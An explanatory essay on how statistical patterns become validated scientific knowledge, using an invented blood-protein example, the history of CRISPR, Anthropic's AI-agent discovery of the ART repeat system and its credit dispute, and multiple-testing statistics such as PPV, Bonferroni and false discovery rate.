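# From statistical pattern to scientific knowledge: validation in AI-assisted discovery

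## What separates a pattern from scientific knowledge?

Validation is the work scientists do to find out whether a regularity in their data is real, what produces it and whether it matters. Before validation, the regularity is only a pattern, such as two quantities that rise together or a bump in a curve where theory predicts a smooth line. Many patterns do not become accepted knowledge. The distinction between patterns and knowledge has become more pressing because computers find patterns much faster than people can check them.

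The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* describes BACON, an early program that looked for constant values and straight-line relations in tables of numbers. It could rediscover Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Computational search now ranges from simple scans for correlations to teams of AI agents, which are language models that receive a goal and tools and carry out many steps by themselves. One study of blood proteins and four neurological diseases, *Mendelian randomization identifies proteins involved in neurodegenerative diseases*, ran 13,377 tests. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, describes agents that generate hundreds of hypotheses in minutes and run thousands of experiments in hours. Such systems can propose many candidate laws, but as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues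 (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the scientific value of these proposals depends on verification.

In an invented example, a hospital freezes blood from 10,000 healthy adults and follows them for ten years, during which 400 have a heart attack. A laboratory then measures 3,000 proteins in the stored samples, and software compares the 400 with everyone else. The level of one protein, Q, averages 20% higher in the people who later had heart attacks. This difference is a real pattern in those 10,000 samples, but whether it holds beyond them is still unknown.

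### Data and phenomena

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguish data from phenomena, which explains why the 20% is not yet a fact about heart disease. Data, in their usage, are the records that a particular experiment produces, such as thermometer readings, photographs or test scores. Phenomena are the stable features of the world for which those records are evidence. Scientific theories explain phenomena, but mostly do not explain data.

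Their example is the melting point of lead. A chemist establishes it by averaging a series of thermometer readings rather than relying on one. The readings differ slightly even when the equipment works well, because each depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer, the gap between metal and sensor, and the instant at which the observer notices the lead starting to melt. If the small disturbances behind this scatter are independent, roughly equal in size, and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the average is a good estimate of the true melting point, even if no single reading matches it. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but no theory will explain why one particular reading was 327.3 °C.

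Measurements of protein Q likewise depend not only on the person's blood but also on the test kit, the hours since the last meal and the years in the freezer. Over 10,000 people, most of these disturbances average out, but systematic ones do not. Suppose the hospital recruited its older volunteers first, so that their samples spent two more years in storage, and suppose that readings of Q drift upward in frozen blood. Because older people have more heart attacks, the software would find its 20% difference. The pattern would be real in the data, but the longer storage would have caused it.

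According to Bogen and Woodward, a real phenomenon should show up through several procedures that yield quite different data. An effect that appears in only one specialised body of data, or that changes with the details of the procedure, is probably an artefact. Weak neutral currents, a rare kind of interaction between particles, passed this test in 1973. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks and thought that roughly 100 contained evidence of neutral currents. An American laboratory used electronic detectors instead, and in its crucial run counted 8 of about 330 records as evidence. Either result alone looks weak, but the two instruments had different faults, and a fault in one could hardly account for the result in the other.

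Such thin evidence is normal in fundamental physics. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes discovery in that field as a statistically significant deviation from what the best current models predict, rather than one unambiguous event. A reported deviation may also not be real. In the early twentieth century, French physicists reported a nonexistent form of radiation, N-rays, partly because the recent discovery of X-rays had led them to expect something similar.

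*The Interplay of Data Phenomena and Models*, by Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, questions so sharp a line between data and phenomena. It points to scientific AI, where researchers routinely infer models straight from data and use them to predict more data. That is a fair account of much machine learning, but it doesn't solve the freezer problem. A model that learns from some of the hospital's samples and predicts the rest will learn the drift along with the biology, so its accuracy will look excellent even though part of what it learned is the drift.

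### Discovery and justification

Philosophers have long distinguished finding something from establishing it. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) called the way a thinker finds a theorem the context of discovery, and the way he presents it to a public the context of justification. On this view, discovery happens inside a person's head and need not be logical, while justification is communal. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, stresses that justification requires a public who share a language and can check claims against the world and against one another.

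If we separate how a claim is found from how it is justified, its origins need not count against it. The chemist August Kekulé is supposed to have seen the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemical evidence supports the structure whether or not the story is true. Mo applies the same reasoning to AI. In a collaboration with DeepMind, neural networks found patterns in the mathematics of knots, and mathematicians then proved the theorems that the patterns suggested. Nobody could follow the networks' internal workings, but the proofs established the theorems without relying on them.

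In practice, the contexts of discovery and justification overlap. William Whewell, in his 1840 work on scientific method, counted testing as part of discovery. The historian Thomas Kuhn made a similar point using the case of oxygen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained the gas, but Scheele's work did not appear in print until after 1777, and Priestley did not recognise his as a new gas. Antoine Lavoisier built a theory of combustion on it in 1777, yet thought oxygen was a "principle of acidity" and not an element. Chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and 1777, but no single act in that period was the discovery.

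In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) see the same overlap between discovery and justification in research with AI. They argue that AI has accelerated discovery far more than justification, but warn against concluding that machines now discover and people justify afterwards. A mechanism that an AI system proposed as speculation becomes the reason for choosing a measurement, and a method it suggested becomes the analysis code. By the time anyone tries to justify the result, the justification already contains unexamined parts of the discovery.

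How a pattern was found also matters for statistical reasons. If the hospital had tested only protein Q, a 20% difference would be fairly impressive. But it tested 3,000 proteins and picked out the most striking, and a search that wide will turn up some striking differences by luck. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether the hospital tested one protein or 3,000. Mo cites an evaluation of two automated research systems in which faults such as choosing favourable datasets or selecting results after the fact were easy to overlook in the finished paper. The evaluators needed the logs and the code to catch them.

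A more modest distinction survives these objections. Aufrecht (2018) explains in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts* that the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene treats the contexts as two questions to ask of any claim at any time: how did someone come to accept it, and is it justified? Aufrecht doubts that Reichenbach meant quite this, since his context of justification was in large part a tidied description of scientists' reasoning, errors included. Hoyningen-Huene's version is still the better working tool, because it lets finding and testing overlap in time and lets the history of a search count as evidence where it bears on whether the claim is true.

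### Four questions about one protein

Justifying a claim about protein Q requires answering four questions: whether the pattern recurs in new data, whether it holds under intervention (deliberately changing one thing to see what else changes), what produces it, and whether it matters to anyone.

Scientists can check a result by reproduction, reanalysis or replication, and writers often confuse the three. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. A colleague who runs the hospital's code on its file should also get 20%; if she doesn't, somebody has made a mistake or left out a step. Reanalysis means applying a different but reasonable method to the same data. She might adjust for age differently, or leave out people who were taking heart drugs at the start, and see whether the difference stays near 20% or shrinks to 3%. Replication means repeating the study with new data,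 such as fresh blood samples from another 8,000 people at another hospital. Reproduction would never expose the freezer problem, and reanalysis would expose it only if someone thought to adjust for storage time. Replication would expose it if the second hospital stored its samples differently, which is a reason to vary the instruments as well as the people.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) requires a replication's results to be consistent with the original's, given the uncertainty in the system under study, but not identical. A figure of 16% at the second hospital could therefore well count as a replication. If the difference also appears in populations unlike the original one, the result is generalizable in the report's terms.

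The National Academies found that some fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably, while others use them in opposite senses. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, applied "replicability" to the reuse of a study's original materials, reversing the usage in clinical research and the social sciences. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that studies research quality, acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data. It now reserves "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data, and uses "robustness" for analysing the same data differently. The labels matter because passing one check does not imply passing another. SCORE, a large programme that applied all these checks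 to published claims in the social and behavioural sciences, found that each captures a distinct aspect of credibility, according to the Center's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

Suppose the second hospital does find the difference. Q could still rise alongside whatever harms the heart without causing the harm itself. To find out, doctors randomly assign 6,000 people at high risk to receive either an antibody that halves their level of Q or a placebo, with 3,000 in each group. Five years later, there have been 150 heart attacks in the treated group and 152 in the placebo group. The pattern is real, but halving Q has had no detectable effect on heart attacks. A trial of this size could miss a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

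The next step is to find the mechanism, meaning the parts and activities that produce the pattern. Laboratory work might show that inflamed artery walls release a signalling molecule, that the liver makes more Q in response, and that the same molecule weakens the fatty deposits whose rupture causes heart attacks. This would explain why the trial failed, since the antibody removed Q, a by-product, without affecting the signal.

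Whether Q matters depends on who would use it. Doctors already estimate risk from age, blood pressure and smoking. If their existing score flags 70 of every 100 people who go on to have a heart attack, and adding Q raises this to 71 while flagging the same number of people overall, a clinic would probably not pay for the test. A company looking for a drug target would still care a good deal about Q, because it led researchers to the signal upstream of it.

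C-reactive protein, which the liver releases into the blood after injury or infection, is a real counterpart to Q. *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes* cites a pooled analysis in which a level one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a 37% higher risk of coronary heart disease, after adjustment for the classic risk factors. Researchers then used Mendelian randomisation, in which genetic variants stand in for a trial, to test whether the protein causes the disease. Some people inherit variants that raise their C-reactive protein for life, and because these variants are inherited more or less at random, carriers resemble the treated group in an experiment. The risk ratio for a genetically raised level was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13), so the protein is unlikely to be a cause. It may still improve risk scores, though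 apparently only a little.

The genetic method can also mislead. Variants in the gene for the interleukin-6 receptor are also associated with different levels of C-reactive protein, and an analysis that relies on them makes the protein look protective. *Incorporating biological and clinical insights into variant choice for Mendelian randomisation* says this is likely because those variants act mainly on the receptor, which is upstream of C-reactive protein in the inflammatory response and is probably the true cause. An analyst who did not know the mechanism could easily misread the result.

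Researchers now use the method to test many possible causal links at once. *Genome-wide analysis of 439 mass spectrometry-based proteomic profiles*, which used data from 15,035 people in Scotland, tested 398 blood proteins against 79 common causes of illness and death and reported "putative" causal links for 13 of the proteins. The word "putative" is appropriate because the researchers did not change anyone's protein levels.

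### Other orders, and missing steps

With real findings, researchers often do not answer the questions in the convenient order of the Protein Q example. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a doctoral student, noticed bursts recurring at a fixed interval in the chart recordings of a new radio telescope. She could not explain them, and kept collecting data. Antony Hewish and others later explained the bursts as signals from a new kind of star, called a pulsar. Researchers could not test this by intervention, because they cannot adjust a pulsar. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, use the episode to show that a discoverer need not understand what she has found.

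Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in nineteenth-century Vienna, found that hand-washing reduced deaths from fever in a maternity ward before there was an accepted mechanism to explain why. The medical profession of his day largely rejected the finding. With the Higgs boson, the mechanism came first. Physicists worked out how particles might acquire mass decades before experiments at CERN detected the predicted particle.

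A search can include its own test of usefulness. Duede and Friedman describe a system in which a language model wrote rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, with the items arriving one at a time. A separate program scored each rule by the number of bins it used, and the good ones went back to the model for improvement, through about a million rounds. The final rule packs items tightly but avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fit. At each round, the system checked only whether a rule saved bins, and people worked out afterwards why this one did.

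Explaining the mechanism is the step that scientists most visibly do without. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) reviewed papers from natural-science journals and found that 70.2% set out to explain a mechanism, leaving about 30% that did not. Some of those papers presumably rely on a mechanism explained in another paper, so the share of findings that nobody ever explains is likely smaller.

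## How was the CRISPR pattern explained, and how far has the AI-found ART pattern got?

CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as a row of odd DNA repeats that nobody could explain. They took 20 years to show what the repeats were for, and a medicine based on CRISPR was approved 16 years after that. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced that its agents had found another row of odd repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody yet knows what this system, which Anthropic calls ART, does. The evidence about it is roughly what biologists had about CRISPR in 2002.

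### CRISPR from 1987 to 2007

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Next to the gene they found a sequence of 29 DNA letters that appeared five times, almost unchanged, with 32 letters of other sequence between copies. Such even spacing was very unlikely to arise by chance. Ishino's group reported the repeats at the end of their paper and wrote that they did not know the repeats' biological significance. As far as anyone knew then, the repeats might have been peculiar to one species.

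In 1993, Francisco Mojica, then a doctoral student at the University of Alicante, reported similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe belonging to the archaea, single-celled organisms only distantly related to bacteria. By 2000 he and his colleagues had found such repeats in 20 microbes. This showed that the repeats were not peculiar to one organism and suggested that they had a useful function, but the survey could not identify that function.

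The early guesses about what the repeats do were wrong. Mojica first proposed that they help a dividing cell share out its DNA between its two daughters, and in 1995 he reported that extra copies disturbed the cells that received them, which seemed to support the idea. In 2002 Kira Makarova and colleagues predicted that a group of genes often found together in microbes formed a DNA repair system. The same year, Ruud Jansen and colleagues in the Netherlands noticed that genes from this group sit beside the repeats and are missing from microbes without repeats. They named the genes *cas* and the repeats CRISPR, for "clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats". Also in 2002, researchers cataloguing small RNA molecules in an archaeon found that its cells copy the whole row of repeats into RNA and cut the RNA into short pieces. Biologists knew by then that the repeats were widespread,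 but they still did not know their purpose.

The best clue came from the spacers, the sequences between the repeats. Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with databases of known DNA. Only 88, about 2%, resembled a known sequence, but roughly two-thirds of those 88 matched viruses or plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that pass between bacteria. One spacer in an *E. coli* strain matched a virus called P1, and that strain was known to resist P1. Several journals rejected the paper before it appeared in 2005. Two groups in France published similar matches the same year.

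The matches ruled out the idea that spacers were meaningless filler, and Mojica proposed that they gave immunity. But the evidence was still a correlation. A bacterium might have survived an infection for some unrelated reason and kept a piece of the virus's DNA afterwards, in which case the spacer would have played no part in stopping the infection.

Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues tested this in 2007. Most of them worked for Danisco, a food company interested in the question because viruses kill the bacteria that turn milk into yogurt and cheese. They exposed one of these bacteria, *Streptococcus thermophilus*, to two viruses and collected nine resistant variants. Each had gained between one and four new spacers that matched the viruses. This result alone would also have fitted the scar explanation, so the team inserted the new spacers into bacteria that had never been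 exposed to the virus, and those bacteria became resistant. Removing the spacers eliminated the resistance. The bacteria also lost their resistance when the team disabled one of the *cas* genes, now called *cas9*, even though the spacers were still there. These experiments ruled out the scar explanation and showed that spacers cannot protect a cell without a Cas protein.

### From immunity to a medicine

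The 2007 experiment showed what CRISPR does for a bacterium but not how. In 2008 Stan Brouns, John van der Oost and colleagues showed that in *E. coli* a group of Cas proteins cuts the long RNA copy of the array into short guides, each carrying one spacer. They also designed spacers against a virus of their choice, and bacteria carrying them resisted it.

Many biologists expected the guides to attack the virus's RNA, because plants and animals have a defence that works this way. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer tested the idea, also in 2008, with a bacterium whose spacer matched a gene on a plasmid. They interrupted the matching stretch of the plasmid with an intron, a piece of sequence that removes itself from the RNA copy of a gene but stays in the DNA. The RNA still matched the spacer, but the DNA no longer did. The plasmid got into the bacteria unharmed, so the guides must have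 been attacking DNA. This mattered later because a system that attacked only RNA could not have edited a genome.

By 2011 other groups had found that the *Streptococcus* system cuts DNA at a fixed point within the match, and that Cas9 needs a second small RNA to work. In 2012 Martin Jinek, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues put purified Cas9, the two RNAs and DNA in a test tube. Cas9 cut the DNA where the guide matched it, which showed that cutting needed no other ingredient from the bacterial cell. The team then joined the two RNAs into one and designed five guides for five sites in a jellyfish gene, all of which worked. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Vilnius independently reported programmable cutting by Cas9 that year.

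Cas9 might not have worked in human cells as it did in a test tube. Human cells wrap their DNA tightly around proteins and keep it inside a nucleus, so a bacterial protein might never have reached its target. In January 2013, the groups of Feng Zhang and George Church each reported that Cas9 could edit DNA in human cells. Church's group achieved editing rates of 10–25% at one site in a common laboratory cell line, but only 2–4% in stem cells.

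British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, in November 2023, and American regulators followed in December. It treats sickle-cell disease, an inherited disorder in which misshapen red blood cells block small vessels and cause attacks of severe pain. Doctors take out a patient's blood stem cells, use Cas9 to disable a genetic switch that keeps fetal haemoglobin turned off, and return the cells. Laboratory experiments could not establish whether this would prevent attacks in patients. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients who had been followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe attack.

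### How the agents found ART

Anthropic's agents were searching for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the search as the first result of a research group the company formed in spring 2026.

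In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that conventional database searches sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they miss any oddity that nobody thought to list. Human experts can spot such oddities by looking, but the databases double in size about every four years and experts cannot keep up. The team wanted to know whether a language model could help examine the sequences.

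Researchers gave Claude one research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. The search ran without human input and took 949 agent sessions and 21.5 hours, according to the paper's figures as given in Constantin (2026), *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic rounded these figures to about 950 agents and 21 hours. In each task, one agent planned and did the work, and a second reviewed it. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

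ART was a side finding of this search. An agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed its report. Yoon and colleagues traced the behaviour to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

ART stands for "array-associated reverse transcriptases". An ART system combines a reverse transcriptase with a neighbouring partner gene and an array, which is a row of DNA repeats at regular intervals. It occurs in jumbo phages, which are bacteria-infecting viruses with unusually large genomes. Reverse transcriptases in bacteria often come with a partner protein and some non-coding RNA, but the array is unusual.

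ART resembles CRISPR in its layout more than in its components. According to Constantin, an ART array has 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat, and no ART system has *cas* genes nearby. Each unit of the array is about 200 letters long, roughly three times as long as one repeat plus one spacer in Ishino's *E. coli*.

### What the laboratory tests showed

Anthropic's scientists then tested whether the array does anything, and found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs when a *Staphylococcus* phage infects its host. Constantin reports that in published data from such a phage, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

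The tests show that the array is copied into RNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) concludes from this that the repeats are used for something. That is likely but doesn't quite follow, because cells copy a good deal of DNA into RNA to no known purpose. The array's 8% share of the virus's RNA is better evidence, since a virus that made so much useless RNA would probably lose out to one that didn't.

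Constantin notes that Anthropic's scientists have not yet shown any activity in the enzyme, let alone that it uses these RNAs. Yoon and colleagues write that the results "suggest" a system in which many different RNAs direct the enzyme. That caution is justified, because most of the evidence so far that the array and the enzyme work together is that they are neighbours in the genome, as genes that work together often are.

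Anthropic links ART to gene editing because only a handful of known systems share its features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. But any working reverse transcriptase makes a DNA copy of something, so "cut, copy or paste" covers nearly everything ART might do, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. In its announcement, the company also compares the find with restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific short sequences, with the heat-proof enzyme used in the standard method of copying DNA, and with CRISPR. Each of these began as an oddity in a microbe and became an important tool. They are famous because they worked, though, so they are little evidence of how often an odd sequence leads to something useful.

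### Is it a discovery, and whose?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a "Claude-led discovery" of a molecular machine that might become a new way to edit genes. Some biologists objected, and one wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) notes that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

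The history of CRISPR mostly supports this objection. Ishino's group came across their repeats while working on something else, and explaining them took many laboratories two decades. Still, calling the search "easy" is a little unfair. Nobody had published the ART array, although its enzyme was already known and the sequences were in a database. Yoon and colleagues are also more careful than Amodei, concluding in their abstract that language models can "initiate" biological discoveries.

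Recul summarises the mixed verdicts that other scientists gave CNN. Feng Zhang, whose group was among the first to edit human cells with CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and showed neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin credited the agents with "grunt work" under expert direction, and noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had really changed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. He added that the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge is "where most of the work lives".

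Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who studied these systems for his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the agents were first. He told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) refers to researchers who say they have studied the structures since 2022. Mestre had used Claude heavily and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private account, so he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), but Mestre has stopped using Claude. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than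 "autonomous discovery" implies.

Outsiders cannot settle this at present because they cannot read Mestre's drafts. The agents' transcripts are not enough to settle it either, because a model that had already seen the pattern in training might produce similar ones. The transcripts show an agent examining raw DNA and counting repeats, and the internal signals that Yoon and colleagues found are consistent with a general ability to notice repetition.

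The dispute affects who gets credit and how to judge what the agents can do unaided, but it has much less bearing on whether ART is real. If Mestre did find the same arrays independently, an error in Anthropic's analysis would be less likely. But the finding would probably count as reanalysis rather than replication, because both searches may well have used the same public sequences.

### The experiments that could establish a function

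The paper appeared on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed. Anthropic's announcement, last revised on 28 October, still described ART's function as unknown. That doesn't count against ART after only five weeks, and work on similar systems gives a good idea of which experiments should come next.

An obvious experiment is to purify the enzyme, give it RNAs from the array and see whether it makes DNA. As a control, the researchers would repeat the test with a version of the enzyme whose active site they had disabled. If only the intact enzyme made DNA, that would show that it is active and can use these RNAs, but not whether it does so in nature.

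For that, they could pull the enzyme out of infected cells, see which RNAs come with it, and sequence any new DNA. Samuel Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University began studying DRT, a family of bacterial reverse transcriptases, in much this way. The group first showed that the enzyme binds a nearby stretch of non-coding RNA, as the biotechnology news magazine GEN reported. The DNA that the enzyme makes turned out to contain a gene that the bacterium otherwise lacks, and creating this gene stops the infected cell from growing. In *Protein-primed homopolymer synthesis by an antiviral reverse transcriptase*, Tang, Žedaveinytė and Burman found, with the help of detailed images of the molecules, that the enzyme in a related system makes long strings of a single DNA letter. Either answer would have been hard to guess from the layout of the genes.

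Biochemistry of this kind shows what an enzyme makes, but not how it benefits the organism. Researchers find this out by removing the parts one at a time. *Structurally related phage helicases trigger type III-A3 retron-mediated anti-phage defense* describes a bacterial system with an enzyme, an RNA and a partner protein, much like ART without the array. The system protects *E. coli* against several phages, and all three parts are essential. The same experiment on ART would involve deleting the enzyme, the partner gene and the array in turn, and counting how many new phages each altered phage produces.

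Testing ART is difficult for two reasons. First, ART belongs to the virus. Gao, Altae-Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Enzymatic Activities Mediate Antiviral Immunity in Prokaryotes*, tested predicted defence systems by putting them into bacteria and exposing the bacteria to phages. To test ART, researchers would have to alter a jumbo phage, and some jumbo phages surround their DNA with a protein shell that keeps cutting enzymes out. Second, ART may matter only in certain conditions, such as when the host has a particular defence or a rival phage infects the same cell. The *E. coli* system responds only to certain phage proteins, so a test with the wrong phage would have shown no effect. Similarly, normal growth in a phage without ART would not prove that ART is useless.

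If the RNAs are guides, they should match their targets. Researchers can search for matches by computer with little effort, as Mojica did, but they should probably expect few, since about 98% of his spacers resembled nothing on record. A stronger test, which Barrangou's team used, is to change one unit of the array to match a new target and see whether the system now acts on that target. If it does, the array works as a set of guides. If the array's sequence makes no difference to what the system acts on, the resemblance to CRISPR is probably superficial.

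Feng Zhang's laboratory has already taken one group of CRISPR-like repeats through much of this process. Like ART, these TIGR-Tas systems occur mostly in phages and have regularly spaced repeats. According to MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies*, the repeats encode RNA guides, which interact with an RNA-binding part of the Tas protein. In some Tas proteins, that part is next to one that cuts DNA, which gave the researchers a strong hint about what to test. ART's partner protein has no known function, so the researchers studying it have fewer clues about what to test.

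Asking whether ART can edit genes would make sense only after all this. Researchers would have to show that they can direct it to a chosen sequence, first in a test tube and then in human cells, and that it changes that sequence without much damage elsewhere. Even if ART has a clear and interesting function in phages, it could still be useless as a tool.

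## Why does a wider search find more false patterns?

The evenly spaced repeats in ART would be too regular to attribute to chance however many sequences the agents had read. Most searches turn up weaker patterns, such as a protein whose average level is slightly higher in sick people than in healthy ones, and many such patterns arise by chance. A wider search finds more of these chance patterns. It also tends to test less plausible hypotheses, so a smaller share of what it finds is true.

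### What a positive result is worth

Researchers usually judge a difference by its p-value, which is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large if no real one existed. Many fields call a result positive, or "statistically significant", when its p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, about one in 20 tests of a false hypothesis comes out positive. If none of the hospital's 3,000 proteins had anything to do with heart attacks, about 150 of them would still test positive. If there were no real links to find, a search of 13,377 tests, like the one on blood proteins and neurological diseases, would produce nearly 670 positive results.

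People often take a p-value of 0.05 to mean that a finding has a 95% chance of being true. It doesn't, because that chance also depends on two other numbers. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that is really there, and it rises with the size of the effect and of the sample. The prior probability is the chance that the hypothesis is true before anyone runs the test. Together with the threshold, they determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are true:

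PPV = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

Suppose software tests 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, with 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. 80% of the 100 true hypotheses come out positive, which is 80, and 5% of the 9,900 false ones do, which is 495. Only 80 of the 575 positive results (14%) are therefore true, even though nobody has made a mistake.

Repeating every positive test on new data removes most of the false results. Of the 80 true positives, 64 pass again, and so do about 25 of the 495 false positives, which raises the PPV to 72%. After a second replication, 51 true positives and about one false positive remain, and the PPV is about 98%, but nearly half of the 100 true hypotheses have been lost. These calculations also assume that chance is the only source of false results. If the second hospital's freezers cause the same drift as the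 first's, a false result caused by that drift will replicate as reliably as a true one.

Researchers tend to test their most plausible ideas first, so a search through everything measurable includes a larger share of unlikely hypotheses, which lowers the PPV. If only 0.1% of the 10,000 hypotheses are true, the software finds 8 true results and about 500 false ones, for a PPV under 2%. Testing 20,000 hypotheses instead would not lower the PPV if the extra ones were equally plausible, because the true results would double along with the false ones.

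### Are most published findings false?

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis applied this reasoning to research as a whole in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. He expressed the prior as odds, the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests. A positive finding is more likely true than false only if the power multiplied by these odds exceeds the threshold. At 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, that requires more than one true hypothesis for every 16 false ones.

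Ioannidis then adds bias, which he defines as the share of analyses that should have been negative but are reported as positive. This can happen when researchers drop some patients or change the definition of the disease. In his example, a team tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten are truly linked. With 60% power, a variant that just passes the 0.05 significance threshold has a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten. If bias turns a tenth of the negative results positive, the chance drops to 0.044%. He estimates that a finding from a good clinical trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had an even chance of working, but a finding from a large exploratory study of disease risks is true only about 20% of the time.

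Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland replied in 2007 that the paper's assumptions produce its conclusion. The algebra is sound, but nobody has measured its inputs. The 20% figure assumes one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, and bias that turns 30% of negative analyses into findings. Without the bias, the formula gives 62%. *Why Most Published Research Findings are False* (2005), an account of the argument on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, supposes that 200 of every 1,000 hypotheses are true. 80% of positive results would then be true, given 80% power and no bias. Goodman and Greenland also objected that Ioannidis treats all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.0001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04.

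His schizophrenia example shows how hard it is to guess priors. He assumed ten real links, but geneticists have since linked the disease to well over 200 regions of the genome, mostly with much weaker effects than he supposed. Even 300 real links among his 100,000 variants, however, would raise the chance that a positive result is true to only about 3.5%. His argument is therefore strong for very wide searches, where any reasonable prior is low. It is much weaker for published research in general, where measured replication rates are better evidence than assumed priors.

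### The price of strictness

A wide search can use a stricter threshold to avoid false results. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests, so the software with 10,000 hypotheses would use 0.000005. About 19 in 20 such searches would then contain no false results. But power would fall from 80% to about 4%, so the search would find only about 4 of the 100 true hypotheses. Restoring 80% power would require a sample about 3.7 times as large.

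In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a middle course, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the positives. A researcher who can tolerate a rate of 10% sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for each is 10% multiplied by its position in the list and divided by the number of tests. For the twentieth of 10,000 results, this is 0.1 × 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0002. She finds the last p-value that is at or below its threshold and accepts that result and all those before it. In the example, she would typically accept about 20 results, 18 of them true. The cut-off is more lenient when the data contain many strong effects.

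| Method, for 10,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true | True results kept | False results kept | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 0.05 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| One test and one replication | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| One test and two replications | 51 | 1 | 98% |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Bonferroni correction | 4 | 0.05 | 99% |

Replication looks best here partly because it uses more data. If the researchers pooled the samples from the original study and its two replications and applied the Bonferroni threshold once, they would find about 61 true results and almost no false ones. Pooling therefore protects better against chance findings, but separate replications can expose faults specific to one hospital or instrument.

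Geneticists use a strict threshold for statistical significance. A scan of the human genome amounts to roughly a million independent tests of common variants, so they divide 0.05 by a million and require a p-value below 0.00000005. Studies often need tens or hundreds of thousands of people to meet this standard.

Particle physicists face a similar problem when they look for a bump anywhere along a curve. In December 2015 two experiments at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy near 750 GeV. ATLAS's excess had a local significance of 3.6 standard deviations, meaning that chance alone would produce a bump at least that large at that particular energy about once in 6,000 tries. But ATLAS had searched a wide range of energies and would have reported a bump at any of them. Accounting for the whole range reduced the significance to 2.0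 standard deviations, or about one chance in 44. This is called the global significance. For CMS, the local significance was 2.6 standard deviations and the global significance was 1.2.

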